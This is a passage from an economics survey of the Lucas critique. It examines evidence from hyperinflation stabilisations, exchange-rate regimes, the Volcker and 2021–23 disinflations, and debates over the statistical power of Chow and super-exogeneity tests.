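Wicker (1986), in *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, disputed this by constructing monthly unemployment rates for three of the countries. Unemployment peaked at just under 13% in Poland, at least 12% and probably more in Hungary, and 7% in Austria. The historian Harold James (2024) agrees with Wicker, writing in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* that stabilisation did substantial harm, most obviously through recession and unemployment.

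Some of that unemployment would probably have come anyway. James quotes the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who wrote in 1926 that inflation had kept factories busy artificially, because people rushed to spend their money and the state lent to firms that repaid in depreciated currency. Germany's worst months also overlapped with the French occupation of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. About 28% of German trade-union members were out of work in December 1923, and about 9% the following May.

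Even Wicker's figures are far below what a curve with fixed expectations predicts. Suppose people always expect last year's inflation to continue, and each point of unemployment above 5% lowers inflation by one point a year. If every worker lost their job, inflation would fall by 95 points a year, so stopping an inflation of 1,000% would take more than ten years. The four countries did it in a few weeks, with unemployment far below 100%. Their experience rules out fixed expectations under hyperinflation, but it does not show that credible disinflation is painless.

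Evidence from hyperinflations is much less informative about ordinary inflation. When prices double in a month, nobody signs a year-long wage contract, and many sellers set their prices by the exchange rate. If the exchange rate stops falling, prices can stop rising almost at once. In the United States in 1980, many workers had wage contracts lasting up to three years, and even a firm that believes in a new policy cannot respond to it while bound by an old contract.

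Governments also had to do more than announce a change to make it credible. In *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present*, Dornbusch and Fischer (1986) compared these episodes with later ones. Governments fixed the exchange rate every time, and in every case except Italy's at least one earlier attempt to do so had failed. Real interest rates were extremely high for a period around the stabilisations, as one would expect if lenders feared another failure. *Stopping Hyperinflation*, a study of the German case, argues that a government that has balanced its budget must still convince people that the change will last, and that exchange-rate and interest-rate policy helped to do this.

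Outside powers often gave people reason to believe that the new policy would last. The League of Nations managed the Austrian and Hungarian reconstructions, and a large international loan supported the German one in 1924. James finds it odd that economists drew lessons from these cases for the United States, where no outside body would take charge of the budget. Poland is an exception, since its leaders insisted on stabilising without foreign control. A study that counts only successful stabilisations will also make a change of regime look quicker than it was for people who lived through the failed attempts and could not tell which attempt would succeed.

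### Fixed and floating exchange rates

Changes of exchange-rate system provide less dramatic evidence, but they cover a longer period and more normal rates of inflation. The relation estimated is the one between current and past inflation that Sargent had criticised in 1971.

Suppose that prices in one country rise 10% above those of its trading partners. If the exchange rate is fixed, the country's goods become too expensive abroad and sales fall. Firms and unions know that the central bank cannot let the currency fall to restore those sales, so they have little reason to expect further inflation. Under a managed exchange rate, the central bank can let the currency fall by 10% and the money supply grow to match, which economists call *accommodation*. Firms then lose no sales by charging higher prices, and each round of wage claims can build on the last. The more accommodation people expect,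 the more of last year's inflation they will build into this year's wages.

In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found large and statistically significant shifts in the coefficients of wage equations when the behaviour of price inflation changed. The two main shifts came with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of Bretton Woods. In *The Phillips Curve, the persistence of inflation and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith (1991) reported that inflation in both countries was significantly more persistent under managed exchange rates than under fixed rates tied to gold, and that the Phillips curves differed accordingly.

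Alogoskoufis and Smith provide stronger evidence than Blinder's test of a constant Phillips curve, because they measured the persistence of inflation as well as the curve and found that the two changed together.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a shift raises persistence from 0.1 to 0.8. After a year of 10% inflation, an equation estimated under the fixed rate predicts that 1 point will carry over into the following year's wages, but in the new regime 8 points do. In the second year, the equation predicts a carry-over of 0.1 points, while the true figure is 6.4.

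The theory behind the result was less secure than the estimates. Alogoskoufis and Smith used a two-country model to argue that more accommodation makes inflation more persistent. A later comment, *The Phillips Curve, the Persistence of Inflation, and the Lucas Critique*, pointed out a mistake in their derivation: in the model as written, exchange-rate accommodation could have a positive or negative effect on the difference in persistence between countries. The comment also proposed a sensible change to the model that restores the original conclusion.

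Other things could also have made inflation look more persistent. Bretton Woods broke up in 1971–73, just before the first oil shock, and a series of large supply shocks can do this under any exchange-rate system. Changes in the price indexes could do the same. Barsky and colleagues found that American and British inflation was less persistent under Bretton Woods than afterwards, which supports Alogoskoufis and Smith, but they also noted that wholesale prices show noticeably less persistence than consumer prices over the same years. If an older series gives more weight to volatile raw commodity prices, part of the apparent change may come from the index.

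The exchange rate may not be the important part of the regime. After 1979, central banks in Europe became much less willing to accommodate inflation, and they did so to the same extent inside and outside the European Monetary System, which limited movements between its members' currencies. A government can evidently stop accommodating inflation without fixing its exchange rate. The persistence of inflation would then depend on what people think the central bank will tolerate.

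Sweden made a more recent and smaller change in November 1992, when it stopped defending a narrow range for its currency and let it float. Castelnuovo (2006), in *Regime Shifts and the Stability of Backward-Looking Phillips Curves in Open Economies*, built a New Keynesian model with plausible parameters, generated artificial data under separate policy rules for the periods before and after the float, and fitted an ordinary Phillips curve to the results. The critique was statistically relevant, but its economic importance did not seem overwhelming. Because the data came from a model, oil shocks and changes of index did not affect the estimates, but the experiment shows only what would happen if that model were right.

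### The Volcker disinflation

American consumer price inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979. Unemployment averaged almost 10% in 1982 and 1983. If 6% was normal, the excess unemployment of 1980–85 was equivalent to about 13 percentage points for one year. By the usual rule of thumb that each extra point of unemployment goes with a two-point loss of output, the country lost about a quarter of a year's output. At Okun's rate, a ten-point fall in inflation would have meant losing a whole year's output.

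The disinflation caused less unemployment than the old curves implied, but still a great deal. Some of the difference had causes other than expectations. Oil prices fell after 1981, the dollar's rise made imports cheaper, and the consumer price index of 1980 exaggerated inflation because it counted mortgage interest.

Blanchard's 1984 study is important evidence against the critique because the DRI model's Phillips curve stayed stable even though expectations in the bond market changed. The bond result fits *The Reaction of Reduced-Form Coefficients to Regime Changes* (1984), which related the coefficients of an equation for US interest rates to measures of fiscal, monetary and regulatory policy. The coefficients changed by statistically significant and economically meaningful amounts. This evidence suggests that investors noticed the change of regime but people who set wages and prices did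 not.

Stable coefficients in a Phillips curve may hide a change in expectations if unemployment and expected inflation move at the same time. When Volcker tightened policy, unemployment rose, and people gradually came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low. Both changes lower inflation. A single national series cannot show how much each contributed, and a Phillips curve that leaves out the change in beliefs will attribute its effect to unemployment.

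In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022), Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found a way to separate the effect of unemployment on inflation from the effect of changing beliefs about monetary policy. All American states share a central bank, so a change in beliefs about long-run monetary policy should affect them all alike. If unemployment rises more in Michigan than in Texas, and inflation falls more in Michigan, the difference between the two states reflects unemployment rather than beliefs about policy under Volcker. Official statistics did not include state price indexes, so the economists built their own from individual price records going back to 1978. They used goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because national markets largely set the prices of goods such as cars. To avoid mistaking local supply problems for changes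 in demand, they used variation in unemployment caused by changes in national demand for the products each state specialises in.

Suppose an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.3 points, roughly what the state estimates imply. If unemployment rises by 4 points while long-run expected inflation falls by 4 points, national inflation falls by 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 points. An economist with only national data will calculate a slope of 5.2 / 4 = 1.3. If unemployment rises by another 4 points after beliefs have settled, inflation falls by only 1.2 points, and the same economist will report that the curve has become about four times flatter, even though comparing states gives a slope of 0.3 both times.

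Hazell and colleagues found much the same pattern. The curve was already very flat in the early 1980s, and its slope has declined only modestly since. They concluded that most of the sharp fall in inflation came from changing expectations about long-run monetary policy. Surveys of professional forecasters support this conclusion, since forecasts of inflation over the next ten years fell a long way during the 1980s and were very steady by the end of the 1990s.

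The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Blanchard showed that the old equation still fitted the national data in the first years of the new policy, and Hazell and colleagues showed that its explanation for the fall in inflation was probably wrong. If the slope was steep, a later government could rely on a recession to bring inflation down quickly. But if inflation fell mainly because beliefs changed, the same recession would reduce it only slightly once people already trusted the central bank.

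The state comparison measures the effect of beliefs only indirectly. It removes everything that all states share, including oil prices, the dollar and expectations, and then attributes most of what is left to expectations because the surveys moved too. It also assumes that people in Michigan and Texas expected the same long-run inflation. The flat slope is therefore better established than the exact share of the disinflation that came from changed beliefs.

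People were slow to believe in the new policy. Yields on ten-year government bonds peaked at more than 15% in September 1981, almost two years after Volcker's announcement, and did not fall below 10% until late 1985. McCallum had argued that people doubted the Federal Reserve's resolve. *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure* (1990) later tried to measure such doubts, using interest rates on dollar deposits outside the United States to estimate how likely investors thought a return to interest-rate targeting was. The estimated probabilities were plausible. The doubts were reasonable, because in 1982 the Federal Reserve did give up the procedure it had announced in 1979, though it continued to bring inflation down.

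New York's lenders needed only a few months to adjust in 1914. They knew the law and the opening date, and had no reason to suspect that the new Federal Reserve banks would fail to do what they promised. Investors in 1979 had more reason to doubt the Federal Reserve's promise, because it had let inflation rise for more than a decade.

### The inflation of 2021–2023

Forty years later, the United States had another large inflation and a quick disinflation. Consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0% in the year to June 2023. Unemployment was 3.6% in both months.

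The Federal Reserve had changed its rule shortly before, in August 2020, when it announced that after long periods of inflation below 2% it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed households around the announcement and found that most had not heard of it, and that news of it did little to change their expectations. The new strategy may still have mattered by delaying the Federal Reserve's own response to inflation, since it did not raise interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was about 8%. It dropped the strategy in August 2025.

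The state-level estimates are too small to explain the surge in inflation. If unemployment was one point below its normal level, a slope of 0.3 accounts for only 0.3 points of inflation, but inflation had risen by about seven points. Either the Phillips curve had become much steeper or something had shifted it.

Gauti Eggertsson and Pierpaolo Benigno have argued since 2023 that the Phillips curve bends. When vacancies outnumber unemployed people, firms bid against one another for workers and wages rise much faster, as Phillips had thought in 1958. In early 2022 there were about two vacancies for each unemployed American. On a steep part of the curve, a central bank can lower inflation by reducing vacancies without eliminating many jobs, which fits what happened next. Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti compared metropolitan areas, much like the comparison between states, and estimated that the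 slope after March 2021 was more than three times its value before the pandemic. Their evidence is useful because the comparison removes the effects of national supply shocks, though it does not remove those of local shocks. For example, many people moved during the pandemic, and where they arrived in large numbers they raised both rents and employment.

Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard gave supply shocks the larger role in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, published in final form in 2025. They estimated separate equations for wages, prices, and short- and long-run expectations. Most of the early surge came from jumps in energy and food prices and from shortages of goods such as cars. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its effect grew and lasted longer. This account has the advantage of explaining why inflation rose at about the same time in Europe. Inflation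 peaked above 10% in the euro area, although the labour market there was less tight than in America.

In a 2025 paper, Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier also kept the slope flat but put more weight on expectations. In their account, broad supply shocks raised people's near-term inflation expectations, which fed into prices, while the labour market played a small part. Their result depends on which measure of expectations is used. In a University of Michigan survey, American households' inflation forecasts for the coming year rose above 5% in 2022, but their forecasts for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3%.

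The three accounts are hard to separate with national data, because shortages, vacancies and short-run expectations all rose in 2021 and all fell from 2022 onwards. They agree much more closely about long-run expectations, which barely moved, the opposite of what happened during Volcker's disinflation. In June 2022 the economist Lawrence Summers estimated that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. His estimate fits the early 1980s fairly well, when people had to be convinced that inflation would fall, but in 2022 most people already expected it to.

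## Statistical tests of the critique and why they disagreed, 1992–2006

The change of regime in 1914 coincided with the start of a world war, and the collapse of Bretton Woods in 1971–73 came just before an oil crisis, so economists could always argue about what had caused a coefficient to change. From the early 1990s, econometricians tried to settle the matter by formally testing whether coefficients had changed at all. The results for American monetary policy were puzzling because estimates of the Federal Reserve's policy rule shifted clearly around 1980, but equations that left out expectations often seemed to remain stable.

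### A rule that changed and equations that did not

In 1999 John Taylor estimated the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule separately for 1960–79 and 1987–97. A year later Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler did much the same, but assumed that the Federal Reserve responds to forecasts of inflation and adjusts its interest rate gradually. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, collected these estimates and added his own for a third version of the rule, used by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer. The table shows how many percentage points the Federal Reserve eventually raised its interest rate for each extra point of inflation and each extra per cent of output above normal.

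| Version of the rule | Period | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1960–79 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Taylor | 1987–97 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1960–79 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1979–96 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
| Estrella and Fuhrer | 1966–80 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Estrella and Fuhrer | 1980–96 | 1.88 | 0.46 |

Taylor's estimates imply that when inflation rose by 4 percentage points before 1980, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by only 3.2 points, so the real rate fell by 0.8 points, which encouraged spending. After 1987, it would have responded to the same rise in inflation by raising its rate by 6.1 points, and the real rate would have risen by 2.1. The difference between the two inflation responses is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

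If American firms and households look ahead, a change like this should have altered the way inflation and output depend on their own past values. Yet Rudebusch cites five studies that found equations of this kind fairly stable, though he notes that some researchers disagreed. Their stability mattered because economists were using such equations to advise central banks. The equations may have appeared stable because people did not look ahead as Lucas had supposed, because the new rule affected their behaviour only slightly, or because the tests missed large changes in the coefficients.

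### The Chow test

The standard test for a change in coefficients dates from a 1960 paper by the econometrician Gregory Chow. The economist fits an equation to the whole sample, then fits it again separately to the periods before and after a suspected break. Separate equations always fit at least as well as a single one, because each can have its own coefficients. The test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. It uses the statistic

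F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − 2k)]

where S is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate ones, k is the number of coefficients in the equation and T is the number of observations.

Suppose an economist fits one equation with two coefficients to 100 quarters of data, and the squared errors sum to 110. Fitting a separate equation to each half gives sums of 48 and 48, or 96 in total. Then F = [(110 − 96) / 2] ÷ [96 / (100 − 4)] = 7. If the coefficients had stayed the same, F would exceed 3.1 in only 5% of samples, so the economist concludes that they changed.

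Now suppose the economy is noisier. The separate equations each leave a sum of squared errors of 192, and the single equation again leaves 14 more than the two together. F falls to (14 / 2) ÷ (384 / 96) = 1.75, and the economist finds no significant change. A test's *power* is the probability that it will detect a real change. When power is low, an equation can pass the test even though its coefficients have changed.

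### Testing for super exogeneity

A Chow test on an equation for inflation or investment cannot show whether a policy change caused a break, and it does not test the critique if policy never changed. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined a property that takes policy into account, called *super exogeneity*. An equation has it if its coefficients stay constant when the process generating its explanatory variables changes. Hendry and Santos point out in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (2010) that no relation can stay constant under every possible change, so super exogeneity always refers to a particular class of changes. Hurwicz had made the same point about structural relations.

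To test for super exogeneity, an economist first estimates an equation for the policy variable and finds the dates when that equation changed. She then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed at those dates too.

In the subsidy example, the first step would reveal the fall in ρ. If firms have rational expectations, the slope of their orders falls at the same time and super exogeneity fails. If they have adaptive expectations, the slope stays the same and super exogeneity holds. Gordon and King had used similar reasoning in their study of money growth and inflation.

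Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied these ideas in 1992 to the demand for money in the United States, the amount people choose to hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates. They concluded that the critique did not apply to their equation. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) built a database of every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one presented. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also reported that British money demand had passed tests of super exogeneity, as had many relations in other studies.

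These results seriously challenged the critique, which economists had cited for almost twenty years as a reason to abandon older models. But households have little need to forecast policy when deciding how much money to keep in a current account, because the amount depends mostly on their current spending and the interest they could earn elsewhere. A stable equation for money demand is therefore weaker evidence about wages or investment, where people commit themselves for years. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on interest rates after 1914 and on inflation under different exchange-rate systems, where the coefficients changed along with policy.

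### Large changes that the tests missed

The literature's conclusions also depended on how often the tests would have detected the critique if it were true. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) generated artificial data from a model in the tradition of Kydland and Prescott, in which the critique holds by construction. He confirmed that policy changes had quantitatively important effects on behaviour in the model, then applied the super exogeneity test to the data. In small samples, the test could not detect that the critique applied.

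Many studies reporting the same result add little evidence if their test usually gives that result whether or not the critique is true. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, Lindé used a similar model to examine a typical set of equations without expectations. He found that their coefficients changed considerably, both statistically and economically, when the rule for money growth changed.

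Hendry and Santos help explain why economists can miss large changes. The tests easily detect a change in the average level of a variable, but they often miss a change in how it responds to other variables. When ρ falls in the subsidy example, the old equation predicts too many orders in years when the subsidy is above normal and too few when it is below. These errors cancel out over time, so they look much like ordinary noise. If the government instead leaves ρ at 0.9 and permanently raises the normal subsidy by 10 units, firms know that the subsidy will now tend to return to the higher level. They therefore order one unit more than the old equation predicts every year, which an economist would soon notice.

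Hendry and Santos show that a test can miss large changes in a model's coefficients when the variables' long-run averages stay the same. They simulated a system of two variables over 100 periods and changed every coefficient three quarters of the way through, choosing new values that kept both averages the same. For instance, the effect of the second variable's past value on the first went from 0.2 to −0.2, and the intercepts went from 1 and 1 to 2 and −0.06. With a Chow test that gives a false alarm in 1% of samples, they detected the change less than 13% of the time. They then left the slopes alone and changed the intercepts only slightly, to 1.05 and 0.95, which did move the averages. They detected this change almost every time, even when it lasted for a single period.

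A central bank that starts to respond more strongly to inflation mainly changes how long inflation lasts and how much it varies, unless it also lowers the average rate it accepts. According to Hendry and Santos, Favero and Hendry concluded in 1992 that changes in averages were essential for detecting the kind of violation Lucas described. The tests were therefore least able to detect the kind of change Taylor had estimated.

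### Rudebusch's simulated economies

Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, thought Lindé's model was too unlike the American economy to settle the question. Business-cycle models of that type do not reproduce movements in output well. Lindé's policy rules also described the money supply, which is hard to interpret as a measure of Federal Reserve policy for much of the post-war period. Rudebusch's own study, published in final form in 2005, used a New Keynesian model with coefficients estimated from American data, and the three pairs of rules in the table above.

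In his model, inflation depends partly on what people expect and partly on the past:

inflation(t) = μ × inflation expected over the coming year + (1 − μ) × weighted average of past inflation + 0.13 × output gap(t−1) + shock

Output also depends on expectations and on its own past, and it falls by 0.09% in the quarter after the real interest rate rises by one percentage point. Rudebusch varied the importance of expectations because the evidence on it was mixed. He set μ at 0 for an economy with no forward-looking behaviour, 0.3 for a moderately forward-looking one, 0.5 for a very forward-looking one and 0.8 for an extreme case that he considered implausible. As he raised μ, he also made expectations matter more for output and for the relevant interest rate.

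For each economy and each pair of rules, Rudebusch generated 5,000 artificial histories, each with 120 quarters under the early rule followed by 120 under the later one. People in the model understand the new rule as soon as it takes effect and believe it will last. He then fitted a standard pair of equations without expectations, one for output and one for inflation, and applied the Chow test at the date when the rule changed. This setup made a change easier to detect than it would be in practice, because economists rarely know the date so precisely and people need time to learn about a new rule.

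He used a test that finds a break in about 5% of samples when there is none. When the rule changed in the three forward-looking economies, the test found a break in a median of about 6% of samples. The highest rate was 15.8%, for the output equation in the very forward-looking economy. On this evidence, an economist studying the post-war United States would probably have found no break even if everyone had rational expectations.

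Rudebusch's explanation was that how much a coefficient changes depends on how much the policy rule changes and how strongly the coefficient responds to it. In the subsidy example, the slope fell only half as far when the current subsidy mattered directly, alongside the forecast. In Rudebusch's models, output and inflation depend heavily on their own past values, and interest rates have only a small effect on output, so a new rule changes the dynamics less.

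The sensitivity of output to interest rates mattered most. When Rudebusch assumed that each one-point rise in the real interest rate cut output by 0.2% instead of 0.09%, economists could detect a change in the output equation more often in most cases. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate for the lower sensitivity first, then the higher.

| Rule change | Moderately forward-looking | Very forward-looking | Extreme case |
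|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 6% / 9% | 9% / 15% | 6% / 8% |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 9% / 18% | 16% / 22% | 8% / 12% |
| Estrella and Fuhrer | 8% / 7% | 16% / 45% | 7% / 12% |

Rudebusch called 0.2 a fairly extreme value, given that his estimate of 0.09 had a standard error of 0.03. But he cited a study that put the effect at 0.16, and he acknowledged that many economists believe spending is more sensitive to interest rates than the data suggest. Even so, the test missed the change more than half the time in every case. With the higher sensitivity, it detected the change in the inflation equation at most 9% of the time.

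More forward-looking behaviour does not always make the critique easier to detect. In the extreme case, inflation and output return to normal very quickly after a shock, whatever the central bank does. Past values have little influence under either policy rule, so their coefficients can change only a little.

Rudebusch left two things out of the experiment that would have made a change easier to detect. The first was a fall in the central bank's inflation target. He acknowledged that the Federal Reserve might have lowered its target and that this would shift the constant in the inflation equation. Hendry and Santos later showed that such a shift in averages is the easiest kind to detect. He also left out the original versions of two of the three early rules, because their responses to inflation were below 1 (0.81 in Taylor's and 0.86 in Clarida, Galí and Gertler's) and his model economies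 had no stable solution under such rules. He raised both responses to 1.1, and raised the later ones to 2.1 and 3.4 to keep the difference between the periods about the same.

### A weak rule and unequal errors

Thomas Lubik of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and Paolo Surico of the Bank of England thought Rudebusch had removed the most important part of the policy change. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006), they studied an economy whose policy rule changes from an inflation response below 1 to one above 1. In their model, unlike in Rudebusch's, inflation depends directly on expected future inflation and not on past inflation. As in the three-equation model, the weaker rule then allows many stable outcomes.

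They illustrate this with a variable that equals *a* times the value people expect for it next period, plus a random shock. Suppose *a* is 0.5. For people to push the variable up by 1 today without a shock, they would have to expect it to be 2 tomorrow, 4 the day after and so on without limit. If we rule out such unlimited growth, the variable can move only when there is a shock. Suppose instead that *a* is 1.25. A rise of 1 today then requires people to expect only 0.8 tomorrow and 0.64 the day after. Because the rise gradually dies away, people's expectations alone can cause it. In a monetary model, a central bank that responds too weakly to inflation has a similar effect to a high value of *a*.

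Stricter policy makes inflation depend less on its past, which is the kind of change the tests are meant to detect, and it also makes the random errors in the economist's equations smaller. Lubik and Surico raised the policy rule's response to inflation from 0.4 to 1.5 and changed the rest of the rule, while keeping the size of the underlying shocks the same. The typical error in an inflation equation without expectations fell from 1.55 to 0.65, and in an output equation from 1.79 to 0.88.

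The ordinary Chow test assumes that the errors are equally large in both periods, and it can miss a change in the coefficients when they are not. Suppose an equation with two coefficients covers 50 turbulent quarters and then 50 calm ones. Fitted to each period separately, it leaves squared errors of 400 in the turbulent period and 100 in the calm one. Fitted to all 100 quarters, it follows the turbulent period more closely, because the data vary more there, and leaves 405 and 120. The 20% increase in the calm period would suggest that the coefficients have changed. But the test adds the two periods together, giving F = (25 / 2) ÷ (500 / 96) = 2.4, which is below the threshold of 3.1 for rejecting stable coefficients.

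Lubik and Surico's correction divides the data from each period by the typical size of that period's errors, so that both periods count equally. In this example, doubling the calm period's figures does this, and raises its squared errors from 100 to 400. The best single equation then lies halfway between the two separate ones and leaves squared errors of about 431 in each period. The test statistic rises to about 3.75, which is high enough for the economist to detect the change.

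Lubik and Surico generated 20,000 artificial histories, each with 82 quarters under the weak rule and 61 under the strict one, to match the American data that researchers usually compare. They adjusted every test to give a false alarm in 5% of samples. The table shows how often the tests found a break.

| Policy change and sample | Equation | Ordinary test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strict, 82 and 61 quarters | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
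| | Output | 3% | 17% |
| Weak to strict, 150 quarters each | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| | Output | 3% | 12% |
| Strict to stricter (1.5 to 2.5) | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| | Output | 6% | 16% |

The correction raised the detection rate about fivefold in the main experiment, and the super exogeneity test improved by a similar amount. But even the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation less than half the time, and longer samples did not improve detection in the output equation. Lubik and Surico suggest that the effect on the output equation may be small.

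The last two rows are closest to Rudebusch's experiment, because both rules have an inflation response above 1. The errors in the output equation then stay about the same size, and those in the inflation equation shrink only moderately, so there is less to correct. With the ordinary test, Lubik and Surico's detection rates of 6% and 10% are well within Rudebusch's range. The two studies therefore agree quite well on similar policy changes.

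They differ over how weak policy was in the 1970s, and the estimates of the early rule do not settle this. Taylor's 0.81 and the 0.86 from Clarida, Galí and Gertler are both about three standard errors below 1, which is strong evidence of a weak response if either version of the rule is right. But the Estrella and Fuhrer version gives 1.46. Lubik and Surico use 0.4, which is lower than all of these estimates. They report that their results hold for other values within the same region, but 0.4 makes the contrast between the periods larger than the published estimates do.

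The comparison also depends on how much past inflation affects current inflation. If the effect is strong, as in Rudebusch's more plausible economies, a central bank that keeps responding too weakly will let inflation rise without limit. In that case, people cannot have expected the weak rule to last. Researchers have suggested that the Federal Reserve followed an unstable rule for a time and abandoned it when inflation got out of control. Neither simulation covers that possibility, since both assume that people expect the current rule to be permanent. Christopher Sims had objected to this assumption in 1982, arguing that people who have seen policy change before will allow for the chance that it will change again.

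Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to actual American data for 1960–2005. The ordinary test found no significant break in the inflation or output equation at any date. The corrected test found a significant break in each of these equations and in the interest-rate equation. They estimated that the interest-rate equation changed in the third quarter of 1980, the inflation equation in the second quarter of 1981 and the output equation in the second quarter of 1983.

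Policy changed first and behaviour afterwards, as the critique implies. This order is much weaker evidence than the simulations, where only policy changed. Oil prices also began to fall in 1981, and limits on the interest American banks could pay were being lifted, so tests that only date a break cannot show which of these changes caused it.

The finding about errors also affects the debate over why the American economy became steadier after 1984. Smets and Wouters had attributed most of the improvement to smaller shocks. In Lubik and Surico's model, better policy alone shrinks the errors in an economist's equations by half or more, which could easily be mistaken for smaller shocks. To compare the two explanations, Lubik and Surico simulated smaller shocks with no change in policy. Inflation became less variable but no less persistent, whereas the change of policy rule reduced its persistence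 from 0.69 to 0.29. Economists have documented a fall in persistence in actual data, so Lubik and Surico favour the policy explanation. Their result does not directly overturn Smets and Wouters's, whose model does not use the kind of simple equations that Lubik and Surico tested.

### Changes that are hard to detect but still matter

Rudebusch knew that the Chow test might have low power, so he also compared the average coefficients under each rule and found the differences modest. One of his measures was the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which economists had used to test Friedman's and Phelps's claim about the long run. Across all the rules, the sum varied by only 0.04 in the moderately forward-looking economy and by 0.18 in the very forward-looking one.

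Whether a change of 0.18 is modest depends on the question. In the very forward-looking economy, Rudebusch's average inflation equation under the early rule of Clarida, Galí and Gertler was roughly

inflation = 0.90 × past inflation + 0.26 × output gap

and under their later rule it was

inflation = 0.73 × past inflation + 0.18 × output gap

Suppose an adviser uses each equation to predict the effect of the government accepting 6% inflation permanently. The first gives 6 = 5.4 + 0.26 × output gap, so output would stay 2.3% above normal. The second gives 6 = 4.38 + 0.18 × output gap, so output would stay 9% above normal. In the economy that generated the data, permanent inflation does not raise output, because people eventually expect it. Sargent described this mistake in 1971, and it is about four times as large under the later rule. Yet the Chow test found a change in the inflation equation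 in only 13.4% of these samples.

For other questions, the change hardly matters. Rudebusch traced how inflation, output and the interest rate would respond over ten years to a sudden shock to each of them, using the coefficients estimated under each rule. The paths were quite similar, so a central bank that wanted to know how inflation would respond to a temporary rise in its interest rate could probably have used either version. But Rudebusch warned that equations that had survived past changes in policy would not necessarily be suitable for evaluating a rule outside that experience.

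Large changes in short-run responses can also go undetected. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated a two-variable system over 120 periods and changed it halfway through. Three of the four coefficients on past values switched sign, and most of the responses to a shock reversed direction. Yet a Chow test with a 5% false-alarm rate found the break less than a quarter of the time, even at its most powerful. An economist who fitted one equation to the whole period would have mixed the two sets of responses, and might have advised a government to do the opposite of what it should.

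Hendry did not regard this as support for Lucas. He argued that forecasting models usually break down because averages shift unexpectedly, and that people cannot know in advance how every piece of information will affect a changing economy. Sensible people would therefore use simple forecasting methods that recover quickly after a surprise, such as expecting the latest figure to continue. They would keep the same method when policy changed, although their forecasts would change, so Lucas's argument would have little force.

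This reasonably describes someone facing an unexplained change, and it fits the slow response to Volcker's announcement in 1979. It fits less well when the change is public and forecasting mistakes are expensive, as they were for New York's lenders in 1914. A firm that kept expecting a temporary tax credit to continue would also lose money on every machine it delayed buying.

Rudebusch also argued that the tests were powerful enough because economists had used them to find breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several models that were supposed to contain only deep parameters, including one that Estrella and Fuhrer had tested. But a test can be good at detecting one kind of change and poor at detecting another, which weakens the argument. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the ordinary Chow test found the change in the interest-rate equation 91% of the time and missed the resulting change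 in the inflation equation just as often. The breaks in the supposedly structural models were still a problem for Lucas's followers, who had built those models so that their coefficients would not change.

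## Structural parameters that also moved, 1999–2014

Since the 1970s, builders of structural models had assumed that deep parameters do not change with policy, usually without testing this. In the late 1990s, economists began applying Lucas's critique of older models to these models too, and they found that several supposedly deep parameters changed over time, often along with policy.

The subsidy example shows how this can happen. An economist who believes that firms have rational expectations estimates b by dividing the slope of orders on the current subsidy by ρ. Suppose that firms actually forecast 0.9 times the current subsidy out of habit. Under the old rule, she calculates b = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, which is correct. When ρ falls to 0.2, firms keep making the same forecast, so the slope stays at 0.9 and she calculates b = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. She will conclude that installing machines has become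 much cheaper, although the technology has not changed. A colleague who ignored expectations and fitted a line to orders and subsidies would find a slope of 0.9 under both rules.

Her estimate of b moves because she is wrong about how firms forecast. It can also move if she is wrong about what firms want or what constraints they face.

### Two kinds of model before and after 1979

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999, revised 2003), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared models with and without expectations, using quarterly American data for 1966–97. Each model had equations for inflation and the output gap, and the same kind of interest-rate rule. In the backward-looking model, inflation and the output gap depended on their own past values. In the forward-looking model, which followed published work by John Roberts, Bennett McCallum and Edward Nelson, they depended on what people expected for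 the next quarter. This model reproduced almost none of the movements in the data, so Estrella and Fuhrer also tried a version in which shocks fade gradually.

They chose three possible break dates from the Federal Reserve's history: its change of operating procedures under Volcker in 1979, its return to something like the old procedures in 1982, and Alan Greenspan's appointment as chairman in 1987. Only the 1979 change clearly affected the interest-rate rule. When they estimated the rule on data up to that date, its typical error was 0.77 percentage points, and it rose to 1.85 points afterwards.

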